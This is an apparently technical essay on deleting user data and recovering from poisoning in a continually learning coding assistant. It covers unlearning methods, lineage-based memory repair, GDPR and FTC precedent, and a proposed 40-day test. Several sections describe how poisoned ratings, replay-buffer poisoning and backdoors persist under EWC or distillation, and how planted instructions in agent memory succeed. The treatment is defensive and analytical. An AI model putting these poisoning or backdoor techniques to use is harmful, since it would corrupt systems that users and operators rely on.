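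Even sharding doesn't isolate his influence in an agent that learns from its own use. Suppose all users see the combined answers of the 20 adapters. If his sessions change one of those answers and a user in another shard approves it, her feedback carries some of his influence into her shard's adapter. Retraining his shard won't remove it. Giving each user answers only from their own shard's adapter would keep his influence within his shard, but that adapter would then learn from 500 people instead of 10,000. This indirect influence is probably slight for a private fact, but it means the operator couldn't honestly call the removal exact.

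*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) finds that when a model is trained in stages, its response to unlearning depends on the order of those stages. After unlearning, models trained on the same stages in different orders had losses of accuracy on a maths test that varied by more than 20%. The paper concludes that no method that ignores the training order can always match retraining. An operator with complete training records can still replay the updates exactly, which is another reason to keep those records.

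### Approximate unlearning

Approximate methods start from the trained model and adjust its weights until it stops producing the deleted material. They usually train on two sets of data at once, one to forget and one to preserve. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these methods on an adapter that had learned to use software tools.

| Method | Deleted material suppressed | Usefulness kept | Results that passed the checks | Relative computation |
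|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 91.8% | 96.2% | 92.5% | 8.4 |
| BLUR | 88.2% | 91.9% | 82.1% | 3.7 |
| LUNE | 86.4% | 93.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| NPO | 81.7% | 88.9% | 72.4% | 1.3 |

LUNE came within about five points of full retraining on suppression with roughly an eighth of the computation, which makes it a good choice for stopping an agent from using an outdated tool. The result is weaker evidence of erasure. A model fully retrained on only the retained material scored just 91.8%, so a model can apparently fail part of the test without encoding any of the removed data. A model can also pass by suppressing an answer that its weights still encode. Zhao and colleagues therefore do not claim exact erasure from weights.

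#### How deleted information comes back

Removing information from one place does little if the agent can still get it from another. Zhao and colleagues tested this by repairing the weights and the stored records separately, then together. The second column gives the share of later actions that still used the invalidated information.

| What they repaired | Actions using the old information | Suppressed in the weights |
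|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 8.7% |
| Weights only | 83.4% | 85.7% |
| Stored records only | 0% | 12.5% |
| Both | 0% | 86.4% |

The agent still found the old information in its notes and saved procedures when only the weights were repaired, and the weights could still produce it when only the records were repaired. In a learning agent, information left in either place can also return to the other. The agent may write something it remembers from its weights into a new note, or the next update may train on a session left in the replay buffer.

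Synchronized Backflow Unlearning, another method that Lin and colleagues review, therefore cleans both together. It blocks retrieval of the deleted facts, removes records made only from them, and trains the model to give nearly equal probabilities to possible answers about them. In a test with public medical questions, the agent's searches returned the deleted material every time before unlearning and never afterwards. The training still only suppresses the facts in the weights, and the test included no long personal history.

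Testers also have to check more than the agent's answers. In tests on the K-Bench benchmark, suppressing a fact only in the answers could leave it just as recoverable from what the agent passed to its tools.

#### When the deletion itself reveals the data

Comparing successive versions of the assistant can reveal what an update removed as well as what it added. Suppose a former colleague has saved the assistant's probability scores for a sentence that names the engineer and his treatment. After the engineer leaves, the sentence becomes 40 times less probable, while the same sentence with other names hardly changes. The colleague can infer that the assistant had trained on the sentence and roughly when the engineer asked for its removal. Lin and colleagues cite experiments in which training records were easier to identify with access to the models from before and after unlearning than with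 access to the original alone.

Certified removal, a method for simple models, mathematically guarantees a limit on how far the cleaned model can differ from one retrained without the person's data. The guarantee covers only the cleaned model by itself, so it may not protect the person from an observer who also queried the original model and can compare the two.

The operator can hide individual deletions by combining many of them with a routine update, and can stop returning probabilities. However, hiding probabilities from attackers also hides them from outside auditors. TAPE, an auditing method, compares the same before-and-after probabilities to check whether unlearning happened.

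### Deleting a memory and what depends on it

Text memories are easier to edit than weights, but current systems are surprisingly bad at handling the consequences of an edit. Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues (2026), in *MEME*, tested six memory systems on 100 simulated histories of a user's personal life or a software project. Three of the tasks concern what happens after a fact changes or disappears:

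- Deletion: the user asks the system to remove a fact, such as a hobby, and the system should stop reporting it.
- Cascade: the user has said that one fact depends on another, such as a medicine on a health condition. When the condition changes, the system should apply the stated rule and give the new medicine.
- Absence: the same kind of change happens, but no rule supplies a new value, so the right answer is that the system no longer knows.

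The systems averaged 17% on deletion, 3% on cascade and 1% on absence. A system got credit only if it answered correctly both before and after the change, so the 83% failure rate on deletion includes cases where the system had never stored the fact properly, not only cases where a deleted fact survived. The deletion task also tests only what the system reports, so passing it is evidence that the system doesn't use the fact, but not that the fact was erased.

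Absence most closely matches the engineer's case. Once his treatment is gone from memory, the assistant should no longer be sure that Thursday releases are a problem.

Jung and colleagues traced one cascade failure through all six systems. Four didn't retrieve the change, and two retrieved it but still gave the old answer. Retrieving more records or removing irrelevant conversation barely improved the cascade scores. The best result came from a system that keeps all its notes in a single file, managed by Claude Opus 4.7. It recorded what each fact depended on and rewrote the dependent facts when something changed. On a smaller set of 20 histories it reached 80% on deletion, 32% on cascade and 59% on absence, at about 70 times the cost of the same system with a small model. Its recall of exact details fell from 95% to 60%. The histories were artificial and the main tests used GPT-4.1 mini,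 so the averages may understate what newer models can do.

#### Withdraw first, then repair

Zhao and colleagues' own method, MemoRepair, relies on lineage instead of expecting a model to notice what has changed. It has four steps:

1. Follow the lineage from the deleted record and immediately withdraw everything made from it, so the agent can't use any of it during the repair.
2. Decide for each withdrawn item whether to drop it, recompute it or rewrite it from the sources that remain. Skills stored in weights get approximate unlearning.
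3. Choose which repairs are worth their cost. The software may choose an item only if it also repairs everything that item needs.
4. Carry out the repairs in order, test each result, and return only those that pass.

In the third step, each item has a value *w* and a repair cost *c*, and the software chooses the items to repair that maximise the total of *w* − *λc*, where *λ* sets how much cost matters. Suppose *λ* = 1 and a project summary has value 1 and repair cost 2. On its own, it isn't worth repairing. But if a skill with value 5 and repair cost 3 needs that summary, the pair is worth (1 − 2) + (5 − 3) = 1, so the software repairs both. A standard minimum-cut algorithm finds the best choice exactly.

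After a deletion, six existing memory systems left between 70% and 90% of the affected items available to the agent. MemoRepair left none, which follows from its design when the record of which items came from which sources is complete. But it didn't restore most of the items it withdrew. It restored 22.4% of those it considered repairable in a test of tool use and 5.1% in a test of long-term memory, where most items couldn't exist without the deleted source. Attempting every repair restored only slightly more (24.6% and 5.5%) and used over 60% more resources.

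Even a few missing links in the lineage can leave many affected items available, because one missing link hides everything further down. With 1% of the links missing, 17.7% of the affected items stayed available, and with 5% missing, 61.8% did.

#### Broad deletion and gaps in the record

Deleting everything connected to a source, as an operator that doubts its lineage may want to do, can also destroy unrelated information. In small experiments for their November 2026 survey, Lin and colleagues planted a target fact in a memory system, deleted it, and compared the result with a memory that had never contained it. Deleting only the source left traces of the target in 1 of 24 memories and kept unrelated information usable in 16. Deleting everything connected to the source left no traces, but no usable unrelated information either. In that system, the connections had spread through the entire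 store. Memories that had never held the target kept unrelated information usable in 22 of 24 cases. In a second experiment, broad deletion removed all 12 original records, the same result as deleting 12 at random.

The damage depends on how densely a system links its records. The connected items ranged from 5 of 96 to all of them across eight other memories. An operator could measure this on test accounts before promising that deletion will spare the rest of a user's memory.

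Lin and colleagues also removed half of the lineage records. A search then missed 36.9% of the derived items when the removed records were scattered at random, and 79% when they formed one continuous gap. A continuous gap is more realistic, since logging software tends to fail for hours at a time. These figures measure items the search couldn't reach rather than secrets that leaked, but they suggest treating everything the assistant wrote during a logging failure as suspect.

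### Deletion and rollback

Suppose the engineer's remark entered the adapter at update 350, and the operator deletes his data from the live system while version 430 is running. Thirty updates later, the operator discovers the poisoning attack and restores version 399. That version learned from his remark, so the rollback restores the remark's influence. If the operator also restores old copies of the memories and skills, his note comes back as plain text. Of the 1,752 versions saved in a year, 1,403 would include training on his remark.

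Permanent logs create a similar conflict. A log that nobody can alter helps investigators trace an attack, but it also prevents the operator from deleting what a departed user wrote. The log should hold random identifiers and links instead of text. Plain hashes of the text aren't safe for short facts, because anyone can hash likely guesses and look for a match. If investigators may need the original wording, the operator can encrypt each person's entries with a separate key and destroy every copy of the key on deletion. The log stays complete, but nobody can read that person's entries. Destroying the key has no effect on text that the assistant has already turned into a skill or trained on.

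The coding assistant's operator could handle deletions as follows:

1. Stop learning from the account and block its memory at once. Take its sessions out of the replay buffer and any waiting batch.
2. Enter the deletion in a ledger of random identifiers. Keep the ledger outside everything that a rollback restores.
3. Withdraw all items on the lineage, along with anything suspect from periods when logging failed.
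4. Delete the sources and whatever came only from them. Rebuild shared items from other people's data and test them. Destroy the encryption key only after this, since the repair may need to read his records.
5. Apply approximate unlearning to the live adapter as a temporary measure. Once a month, train a new adapter from the base model using only data from current users, then delete the older adapters.
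6. Before any restored version goes live, apply every deletion in the ledger that came after it was saved. If the adapter can't be cleaned in time, use one from before the person's data arrived.
7. Rehearse the whole sequence with invented users: store a fact, delete it, restore a backup, let the agent learn again, and try to recover the fact.

The monthly rebuild is the expensive part, at $100,000 in the earlier example, but it limits how long a departed user's data can directly influence the adapter. It also requires the operator to give up old versions that would help against an attack discovered after four months. The operator can keep the test results and lineage of those versions, which would still show when a fault appeared, and start any recovery from the latest rebuild.

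### What the law requires

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased "without undue delay" in cases such as when they withdraw consent and the company has no other legal basis for using the data, or when the company no longer needs it. The company normally has one month to respond and can take two more for complex requests. It may keep data that it needs for a legal obligation or a legal claim, among other exceptions.

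The right covers personal data in any form, including notes, summaries and skills that relate to an identifiable person. Regulators have shown some flexibility about ordinary backups. Britain's regulator, for example, accepts that a copy may stay in a backup until its scheduled replacement if the company puts it beyond use in the meantime. The ledger in the procedure above serves that purpose. Regulators have been less flexible about permanent records. In draft guidelines issued in 2025, the European Data Protection Board advised against storing personal data on a blockchain if doing so would conflict with data-protection principles.

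Whether weights contain personal data is harder to say. Hamburg's data-protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model doesn't store personal data, so erasure requests apply to a system's inputs and outputs but not to the model. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's national regulators, was more cautious in Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December. It said that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. The model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting training data about people from it and the chance of obtaining such data through queries are both insignificant, considering all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. Regulators are to decide this case by case.

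The opinion also covers models developed with unlawfully processed data. Regulators can order a company to erase that data. If that isn't possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, as long as this is proportionate. The opinion mentions unlearning as a way to respond when people report that a model has reproduced their data, but it doesn't establish that approximate unlearning satisfies Article 17.

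The United States has no general federal right to erasure, but the Federal Trade Commission has required several companies to destroy models. In 2021 Everalbum, a photo app, agreed to delete the face-recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to destroy algorithms built with data collected from children without their parents' permission. A 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid included a similar requirement for facial recognition. All three settlements concerned alleged misconduct, so they don't establish that a company must delete a lawfully trained model when one customer leaves. The companies also had to delete whole models, so they didn't have to solve the technical problem of removing one person's influence.

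California's privacy law comes closer to addressing that problem. It gives consumers a right to have their personal information deleted, and an amendment in force since January 2025 states that personal information can exist in AI systems that can output it. The amendment doesn't specify how a company should remove that information from a model's weights.

For the coding assistant, it is therefore unsettled whether an adapter still legally contains the engineer's data if nobody has managed to extract it, how much testing would be enough to decide, and whether suppressing an output counts as erasure. These questions also apply to old versions that the operator saves but doesn't run. An operator in Europe that relies on its adapters being anonymous has to be able to document why. A test of one adapter is not evidence about the next, because the next has learned from another five hours of users'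 sessions.

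## Changing continual-learning methods and their tests

Every method for preventing catastrophic forgetting keeps something from earlier training, such as old examples or weights, a frozen module or an old model's answers. This is harmless in a benchmark because researchers chose the data, but in the coding assistant the method may keep a customer's secret, a hostile rating or the work of someone who has since asked for it to be deleted.

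### Replay

Replay mixes stored examples into each update, so the weights have to keep fitting old data as well as new. *Parameter Efficient Machine Unlearning on Hybrid Resistive Memory based Compute-in-Memory Accelerators* (2026) writes the quantity that training minimises as

average loss on new data + *γ* × average loss on stored examples

where *γ* sets how much the old examples count. Because the formula averages each group separately, an example in a small buffer counts for far more than a new one. With 10,000 new examples, a buffer of 512 and *γ* = 1, each stored example has about 20 times the weight of a new one.

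Replay can therefore preserve what a model learned from poisoned examples. Four poisoned examples about the logging library in that buffer would have almost the same weight as 80 legitimate new ones (4/512 is 0.0078 and 80/10,000 is 0.0080), and would keep that weight in every update until someone removed them. This calculation is an inference from the formula, and an example's actual effect also depends on how well the model already fits it.

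*Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) describes an attacker who can change the labels in a replay buffer but can't change the model. Training then repeats the same corruption in every later update. Users of the coding assistant can't edit the buffer, but they can fill part of it through ordinary use. *On the Effectiveness of Lipschitz-Driven Rehearsal in Continual Learning* (2022) reports that accuracy in image tests fell as more of the stored examples had wrong labels. Learners that store no examples are also vulnerable. Pawlak and colleagues found that poisoning a single task can harm them on both past and new tasks.

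An operator that keeps fewer customers' files in the buffer may make each remaining file easier to detect. The 2022 image study also tried to tell from the model's behaviour which examples were in the buffer, and this was easier with small buffers because training repeated the same few examples more often. The study's own method, LiDER, stops the model's output from changing too sharply around stored examples. It made detection harder and also reduced the damage from wrong labels.

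Some learners use generative replay, replaying synthetic examples from a generator instead of real ones. The generator may have memorised real examples, so it too would need cleaning after a deletion. Generative replay doesn't prevent poisoning either. In *PACOL*, Liu and Ditzler (2023) used poisoned data to make learners that rely on it forget earlier tasks.

When a user withdraws an example, the operator can delete it from the buffer, but this doesn't undo past updates that used it. Adhikari and Kumaravelu found in *An Unlearning Framework for Continual Learning* (2025) that tasks removed by conventional unlearning could resurface during later learning, which they call task relapse. The operator should therefore delete the example from the buffer before the next update and test for it again after later updates.

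### Penalties on changing important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) stores no old examples. It estimates how much each weight mattered to earlier data and makes the important ones expensive to change. *A Practical Trigger-Free Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks* (2024) sets out the reasoning, which starts from Bayes' rule. For old data *A*, new data *B* and weights *θ*,

log p(*θ* | *A*, *B*) = log p(*B* | *θ*) + log p(*θ* | *A*) − log p(*B*)

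The middle term on the right contains everything the model learned from the old data. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, so EWC approximates it with a bell curve centred on the old weights. Training then minimises

*L*(*θ*) = *L*_B(*θ*) + (*λ*/2) × the sum over all weights of *F*ᵢ(*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ᵢ*)²

*L*_B is the loss on the new data, *θ*ᵢ* is the old value of weight *i*, and *λ* sets the strength of the protection. *F*ᵢ, the Fisher information, is the average squared gradient for that weight on the old data, so it is large when a small change to the weight would greatly affect the old answers. With *λ* = 1, moving a weight by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the total loss if its *F* is 100 and 0.005 if its *F* is 1.

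*F* does not depend on whether the old data was honest. Suppose a weight's old value of 1 makes the assistant recommend an insecure setting, and honest new data pulls it towards 0 with a loss of *θ*²/2. If *λF* is 4, the total loss is lowest at 0.8, so the correction moves the weight only a fifth of the way to 0. More honest updates of the same kind would leave it at 0.8 while the penalty keeps the same centre. The operator would have to weaken or recentre the penalty to correct what the assistant learned.

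Experiments support part of this argument. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024) trained a small network on five digit-recognition tasks. By their measure, the weights changed by an average of 3.93 between tasks with EWC and 9.52 with A-GEM, a replay method. They also designed backdoors that depend on the most stable parts of a network, and these kept high success rates under six continual-learning methods. Their attackers could alter the training code or control the training of one whole task, far more than a user can do with ratings.

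EWC can also fail to protect good lessons. In *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning* (2022), Han, Choi and colleagues poisoned the data for a new task to reduce performance on an earlier task of their choice, both with EWC and with a similar method, Synaptic Intelligence. They note that these learners have limited access to old data, so they can't track their performance on each old task. *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners* (2020) had already used a backdoor to make an EWC learner fail on a particular task whenever the attacker chose. An operator that uses EWC still needs a fixed set of tests for old skills.

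EWC still poses a privacy problem even though it stores no examples, because its old weights and importance scores are both derived from user data. After a deletion, the penalty would keep pulling the model towards weights that the departed user's data helped to set. Recomputing the weights and scores requires the old data, which EWC was meant to avoid keeping. An operator could save each user's contribution to the importance scores, *F*, and subtract it later, but this would not correct the old weights at the centre of the penalty.

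### Separate modules

A learner can also give each task its own adapter or part of the network and freeze it after training on that task. Later training can't overwrite the frozen part, so the learner can't forget what it contains. This can also make exact deletion possible. *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning* (2022) achieves exact unlearning of a task but needs extra model space. *Privacy-Aware Lifelong Learning* (2025) also aims for exact unlearning, while keeping old skills and using them to learn new ones.

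The methods in both papers delete whole tasks, but the coding assistant has to delete individual people's data. If the engineer's sessions helped train a dozen task modules, removing his data would mean retraining all twelve. Dividing the modules by company or team would make deletion easier. Storing them would be manageable, since even 10,000 adapters of 200 MB each take up only 2 TB, but each module would learn from much less data.

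Smaller groups also give attackers more influence. Ten hostile accounts are 0.1% of the assistant's users but 20% of a 50-person module's users. Once the module is frozen, honest feedback cannot correct what those accounts taught it, so the operator has to notice the fault and replace the module.

Modules are separate only if they don't learn from each other. If the operator starts a new team's adapter from an existing one, the new adapter inherits whatever the old one learned, and deleting the old one later won't remove that. The same doubt applies to UnCLe, a method by Adhikari and Kumaravelu in which one hypernetwork generates the weights for every task. To unlearn a task, UnCLe trains the hypernetwork until the weights it generates for that task resemble random noise. This requires no old data and had little effect on the other tasks in tests. But the shared hypernetwork also learned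 from the deleted task, so noise in that task's weights doesn't prove that the other tasks' weights are free of its influence.

### Distillation from an earlier model

In distillation, a new model (the student) trains on new data while also learning to match the answers of an earlier model (the teacher), so it copies the teacher's mistakes too. Suppose the teacher recommends the insecure logging setting half the time, while honest feedback supports it 5% of the time. If matching the teacher makes up 90% of the training loss and matching the feedback 10%, the best-fitting student recommends the setting 45.5% of the time (0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 5). The rate falls to about 21% after ten updates if each student becomes the next teacher, but stays at 45.5% if the operator keeps the original teacher.

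An experiment by Guo and colleagues seems to contradict this. They put three ordinary backdoors into an image classifier trained with Learning without Forgetting, a distillation method, and all three failed after two or three new tasks. This is probably because the method trains the new model to match the old model's outputs only on the new tasks' data. If that data doesn't contain the trigger, the new model isn't trained to copy the backdoor behaviour. An insecure default, however, can appear whenever a user asks about logging. Distillation may therefore let a hidden backdoor fade while preserving an insecure default, but the experiment didn't test such defaults.

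Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang (2026), in *Learning with Unlearning*, show why a deletion affects the teacher as well. When someone asks their system to forget a class of images, it removes that class from the teacher's answers and rescales the rest. If the teacher gave the deleted class a probability of 0.5 and two others 0.3 and 0.2, the student learns from 0.6 and 0.4. They acknowledge that the deleted images may still have influenced the ratio between those two numbers. The engineer's remark about his chemotherapy isn't a class, so the operator couldn't remove it from the teacher's answers this way. The safest teacher is a model that never trained on his data, such as a monthly rebuild made after he left.

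Distillation is only one part of their method, which tries to learn and delete in the same network. It measures how much each weight matters to the data it should keep and to the data it should delete, then treats four groups of weights differently:

- It freezes weights that matter only to the retained data.
- It resets weights that matter only to the deleted data and makes them available for new learning.
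- It adjusts weights that matter to both in a direction that increases the error on deleted data with almost no effect on retained data, as long as each step is small.
- It uses the remaining weights for new tasks.

Vahedifar and colleagues report that the method matched or beat the strongest alternatives at both learning and deletion. They tested it with fairly small networks, on images and on touch recordings from 20 people. The method needs the data that is to be deleted, so the operator can't erase the engineer's sessions until it has repaired the weights. The method also can't detect poison that nobody has reported. It would treat the hostile ratings as data to keep and might freeze the weights that depend on them.

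### Forgetting by value in a limited memory

An agent that learns through notes instead of weights has to decide which notes to keep. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Improve*, propose CURATOR, a method for agents on small devices, which gives each memory entry *m* a score:

*ρ*(*m*) = [*V*(*m*) − *λH*(*m*)] / *b*(*m*)

*V* is the entry's estimated value, *H* its estimated harm and *b* its size in bytes. Value is the product of how likely the agent is to retrieve the entry, how much the entry helps, and how far the system has condensed it. Harm is the sum of the risk that the entry is too specific to an unusual past task and the risk that its origin is doubtful. The system judges the second risk partly by the entry's source and by how much the entry resembles a planted instruction.

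The system fills its memory with the highest-scoring entries until it runs out of space. When *λ* is 1, an entry with value 4, harm 1 and 300 bytes scores 0.01, so it ranks below an entry with value 2, no harm and 100 bytes, which scores 0.02. The system also uses this score to help decide which entries to send to other agents and which to accept from them.

| Memory policy | Size | Task accuracy | Planted instructions that worked |
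|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything, favour recent entries | 287 KB | 52.8% | 75% |
| Drop the least recently used | 107 KB | 55.4% | 75% |
| CURATOR | 107 KB | 60.5% | 0% |
| CURATOR without the origin check | 108 KB | 60.4% | 75% |
| Keep everything, search all of it | 287 KB | 62.1% | 100% |

The origin check accounts for the whole improvement in security, and removing it barely changes accuracy. However, when attackers planted 15 entries forged to look as though the agent had written them, up to 30% of attacks succeeded. In a trial with two robot arms and a shared hub, attacks from one agent to another succeeded 66% of the time when the agents shared everything and 2% to 3% of the time with CURATOR.

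The paper's title slightly overstates the results. An agent that kept everything and searched all of it was slightly more accurate than CURATOR, but it was also completely open to attack. Forgetting improved accuracy only compared with policies that searched or chose their entries less well. Accuracy also varied by about ten percentage points between runs, so only the improvements in size and security are clear.

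CURATOR would need additional rules to handle private or withdrawn data. Its score has no term for privacy, so it would keep private information that is useful. Dropping an entry to save space also doesn't ensure that its information is deleted, because the system first tries to condense it, and other agents may already have received a copy.

### Usefulness within limits

CURATOR lets value compensate for harm, so a sufficiently useful entry can stay despite a serious risk. For the coding assistant, fixed limits are safer. Its operator could restate the learning objective as:

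maximise usefulness, subject to

- *ε*(*u*) ≤ *ε*_max for every user *u*
- *I*(*s*) ≤ *I*_max for every source *s*
- *R* ≤ *R*_max

Usefulness covers both new and old skills, so the usual measures of accuracy and forgetting apply. *ε*(*u*) is one user's total privacy loss. *I*(*s*) is the largest change in any test score when training leaves out everything from source *s*, which may be an account, a group of linked accounts or a document. *R* is the time from discovering a fault to restoring a safe state. Measuring *I* exactly would require retraining once per source, so the operator would have to test a sample and use caps for the rest.

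The limits on privacy loss and influence mostly support each other, because capping each user's contribution helps with both. They conflict when operators need to trace a bad answer to the accounts that caused it, because noise that hides one user's effect on the model makes this harder. Linking several accounts to one attacker also requires data that identifies users, which a private system would ideally not keep.

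Privacy conflicts more sharply with fast recovery, which depends on old versions, sessions and logs that complicate deletion. A high *γ* or *λ* protects against forgetting but also slows the correction of a bad lesson. *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (2026) studies a related problem in theory. It uses added noise to certify the removal of a task from a continual learner, but that noise can also disturb the tasks the learner should keep.

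Like quotas, strict limits on influence reduce the agent's usefulness most on rare subjects. Releasing fewer versions to make recovery simpler also makes the agent less useful. There is no formula for choosing these limits, and the operator should set them before seeing how much they reduce accuracy.

### A 40-day test for the coding assistant

The operator could test whether the assistant stays within its limits by running a private copy through 192 updates with simulated users, faster than real time if the computing budget allows.

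| Day | Updates so far | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 0 to 48 | Users work on projects, leave and return. On day 3, one user mentions several made-up secrets. On day 8, 100 users change a preference without saying so. |
| 10 | 48 | Fifty accounts start giving false ratings about a logging library, and a document plants a false note in some users' memories. |
| 15 | 72 | The user with the secrets asks for deletion. |
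| 22.5 | 108 | The tester reports one harmful answer but doesn't reveal which accounts caused it. |
| 22.5 to 40 | 108 to 192 | The operator restores a safe state and resumes learning. Users return, and so do the attackers, with new accounts. |

Version 48 is the last one without hostile ratings, but it contains the secrets that the user later asked to delete. An operator that restores it without removing those secrets will pass the poisoning test but fail the deletion test.

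Each run needs a clean twin, a second copy that receives the same honest users but never the attackers or the user who leaves. Simulated users react to what the assistant writes, so even two clean copies will drift apart. The operator should repeat the whole test about 20 times and use the differences between clean copies as the measure of normal variation. Five results matter:

- **Harm before detection** is the number of extra harmful answers up to day 22.5. For each update, multiply the number of relevant requests by the difference in harmful answers between the test copy and its twin, then add up the results. With 200 requests about the library per update and an average difference of 15 percentage points, 60 updates produce 1,800 harmful answers.
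- **Recovery time** starts with the report on day 22.5. One clock stops when harmful answers return to the twin's level, and the other when the assistant has also passed its release tests and caught up on learning. Restoring an old version may stop the first within hours, while the second runs for days.
- **Residual effect** is the largest difference from the twin, beyond normal variation, on tests for the insecure setting, the false note and the deleted secrets. The operator measures it straight after restoration and again on day 40.
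- **Good learning lost** is (*U*_twin − *U*_restored) / (*U*_twin − *U*_start), where *U* is the score on skills that honest users taught after day 10, and *U*_start is the score on day 10. If the twin scores 70%, the restored assistant 61% and the day-10 version 55%, the operator has lost 60% of the good learning.
- **Total privacy loss** is the highest *ε* for any user over all 40 days, including replay, rejected versions and any retraining during recovery. Without differential privacy there is no upper limit to report, only the minimum that an audit finds.

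The second measurement of residual effect is essential because deleted material can return. *Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal* (2026) requires that earlier deletions still hold and remaining skills survive after every later round of unlearning. *ICCU* (2026) adds that the result shouldn't depend on the order of the requests. The operator could test this by adding a second deletion on day 30 and swapping the order of the two deletions in some runs.

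Running the same stream with replay, EWC, separate modules and distillation would test the inferences about each method. If the inferences are correct, the insecure setting should return after restoration when the operator forgets to clean the replay buffer or keeps a poisoned model as the teacher. The five results should be reported separately, alongside overall usefulness, because an assistant that learns nothing would do no harm in this test and need no recovery.

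### How AOEP-v0 compares

Ding and colleagues also faced the problem that an inactive system can look safe when they designed AOEP-v0, the pilot version of their Always-On Evaluation Protocol. It tests how an agent manages its stored records. In one example, a user sets a billing address, the system restarts and receives the same entry twice, a collaborator proposes another address, and the owner then asks for deletion. The test program delivers these events one at a time and asks neutral questions at the end. The program itself then determines whether the agent followed the rules, without using a language model as a judge.

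The protocol gives separate scores for things an agent must do, such as recording a deletion, and things it must not do, such as revealing a deleted value. In a pilot with nine situations, the main results were:

| System | Duties met, out of 15 | Prohibitions respected, out of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference program that applies the rules directly | 15 | 41 |
| No memory | 0 | 41 |
| Each of three systems that store the text of events | 7 | 40 |
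| Mem0, a package that extracts facts from text | 3 | 36 |

The three text-storing systems searched their records in different ways but failed the same duties. For example, they couldn't report which permissions were current after a change because they had no field for that information. None of the four language models tested, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, met more than seven duties, even when given all the events. The reference program applies the same rules that the test checks, so its perfect score shows only that a system can pass. Ding and colleagues haven't tried adding the missing fields to a system that extracts facts, so Mem0's low score may reflect their setup rather than a basic flaw in extraction.

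AOEP-v0 takes far fewer resources to run than the 40-day test and identifies the exact rule an agent broke, so the operator could run checks like these on every release. But it covers only stored records, not weights. It also checks only whether the agent logged a rollback, not how long recovery took or how much learning was lost. The 40-day test would be worth running before any change to the learning method.

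Ding and colleagues found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, which suggests that few published systems could attempt the restoration. That count is approximate. When a second person labelled 236 of the works without seeing the original labels, the two labellers agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that either had marked for rollback. The 27 also include different abilities, namely reverting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an outside action such as a payment, so the last is rarer than the total suggests. The collection isn't complete, although the researchers searched specifically for work on rollback and related subjects. These problems make the exact number unreliable, but they can't explain why far more works, 269, deal with retrieving stored information.

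### Testing many possible histories

A test with a single scripted stream shows only one way the assistant could develop. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues argue in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* that evaluators should study the range of paths a learning system can take. They propose sandboxes in which many copies learn from different simulated users. Evaluators would pause learning at intervals to measure each copy's abilities and tendencies, then use the results to train a monitor that predicts how a live copy will change, so that the operator can act before it becomes harmful.

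The proposal has no experiments of its own yet, and the paper gives two reasons it might fail. Tiny differences in experience may grow until prediction becomes impossible, as they do in weather forecasting. A system may also have several stable patterns of behaviour, including harmful ones that none of the sandbox runs reach. A single pair of diverging runs can prove that the first problem exists, but no number of successful runs can rule out either problem. Even if all 20 runs of the 40-day test went well, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%, and that figure applies only to histories similar to the simulated ones.

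For the coding assistant, this approach would be most useful for adding variety to the tests. Instead of repeating one script, the operator could change when the attack starts, which library it concerns and how honest users react. However, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose measuring a system's general abilities and tendencies, and they treat individual facts, such as a memorised password, separately. Their measurements would therefore miss a leaked secret, and the operator would still need planted secrets and deletion requests in every run.

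They also recommend circuit-breakers that pause or reverse learning when a monitor can no longer predict the system's behaviour. This could greatly reduce the harm done before detection, because the operator wouldn't have to wait 12.5 days for a report. But if the monitor raised one false alarm a week and each paused learning for a day, the assistant would lose about a seventh of its updates.
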